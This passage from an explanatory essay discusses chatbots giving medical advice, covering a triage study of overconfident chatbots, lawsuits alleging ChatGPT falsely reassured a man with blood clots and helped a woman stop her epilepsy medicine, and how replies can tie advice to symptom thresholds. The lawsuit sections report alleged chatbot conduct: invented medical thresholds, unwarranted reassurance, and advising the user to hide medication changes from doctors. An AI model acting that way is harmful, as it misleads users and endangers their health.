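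Asking chatbots to rate their own confidence doesn't seem to help users spot the most dangerous mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested whether chatbots recommended care with the right urgency for psychiatric cases. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

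### Two lawsuits over medical advice

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, is suing OpenAI over a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes his case as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. Everything below about what ChatGPT wrote is an allegation he would have to prove in court.

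Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes messages from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT when Winters used it. In June 2025, Winters had attacks of dizziness and spent most of his time in a recliner, which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged. It also allegedly suggested that his condition would become serious only after another 8 to 10 episodes. On 13 July, hours before he called an ambulance, he asked about tenderness in his groin. According to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that it was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" and "not something dangerous". His doctors concluded that he had developed blood clots because he moved so little.

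If these quotations are accurate, they contain both a verbal probability ("very likely") and an unqualified reassurance about the same symptom. They also contain a number, "8 to 10 more episodes", that looks like a medical threshold. A user can't tell that it has no more basis than the invented range for the herbal supplement. A made-up threshold is arguably worse than a made-up risk, because it specifies how long to wait.

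The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT warned Winters less often as their conversations grew longer and more personal. In October 2024, when Winters asked about a numb thigh, ChatGPT explained when to seek medical attention and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. According to the complaint, it had stopped giving such advice by the following summer. Tests that ask a single question would not detect this kind of change.

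OpenAI responded, according to The Next Web, that ChatGPT is not a doctor. That is true, but in the German sunscreen experiment, a general disclaimer about a chatbot's reliability barely changed people's trust. The complaint also presents one side's selection from several hundred messages. It says that emergency staff examined Winters on 8 June and considered him stable, so a court may have to decide how much of the delay the chatbot caused.

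In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death in February. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medicine and was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). According to the complaint, she cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 mg to zero (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

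Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports an allegation that ChatGPT advised the engineer to hide her medication changes from her doctors. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that the chatbot also reassured her about warning signs, and that doctors called the reduction in her medication unsafe because it could trigger seizures.

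Stopping seizure medicine unsupervised is a known hazard, unlike the supplement or phone radiation, so a hedge such as "this may carry some risk" would have understated what doctors know. A flat warning is well calibrated here: "Don't reduce this medicine without your doctor. Stopping it can cause seizures, and seizures can kill." A physician Tanatarova interviewed similarly tells users never to use AI to stop or change a medicine without consulting a doctor or pharmacist.

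### Why a symptom needs a threshold

Most of the hazards in the earlier experiments allow time to think. Someone unsure about a supplement can stop taking it and wait years for better studies, but someone with a sore groin after weeks in a chair has to decide whether to act today. No future study will help with that decision. The useful information is about that person, and a few questions or a physical examination can provide much of it immediately.

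The right decision also depends on more than the chance of danger. Let *p* be the chance that the symptom is dangerous, *D* the harm of waiting if it is, and *V* the cost of a visit that turns out to be unnecessary. Going now is the better choice when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *V*

If waiting with a blood clot is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the user should seek care whenever the chance of a clot is above about 1%. At a 2% chance, an assistant could accurately describe the symptom as "very likely minor" and still lead the user to stay at home by mistake.

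A typical hedged reply to the groin question might be:

"Groin pain usually comes from a muscle strain, but it could be something more serious. You may want to see a doctor if you are concerned."

Nothing in it is false. But "if you are concerned" makes the user's own worry the threshold for seeking care, which is no help to someone who asked because they didn't know whether to worry. A calm person with a clot would stay at home, and an anxious person with a strain would go to hospital. A better reply would be:

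"Call an ambulance now if you are short of breath, feel faint, have chest pain or are coughing up blood. If not, get the leg examined today, even if the pain is mild. Groin pain is usually a strain, but after weeks of sitting it can also come from a blood clot, and I can't tell which from here."

This version is just as uncertain about the cause, but it ties each action to something the user can notice. It also helps when users leave out important symptoms, as many did in their first messages in the Oxford trial. A user who hadn't thought to mention feeling faint may recognise it in the list. The last sentence of the reply expresses the assistant's own uncertainty, which an examination can resolve. The reply contains no percentage because the assistant doesn't have one for this user, and the advice would be the same at 2% or 20%.

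The thresholds have to come from medical guidance, since a model that makes them up could produce another figure like "8 to 10 episodes". If 2% of the people who get this reply have a clot, the threshold will also lead 49 out of 50 to have the leg examined when there is no clot, and some of them may take the next warning less seriously. None of these studies tested whether a hedge or a threshold was better at getting the right people to a doctor.
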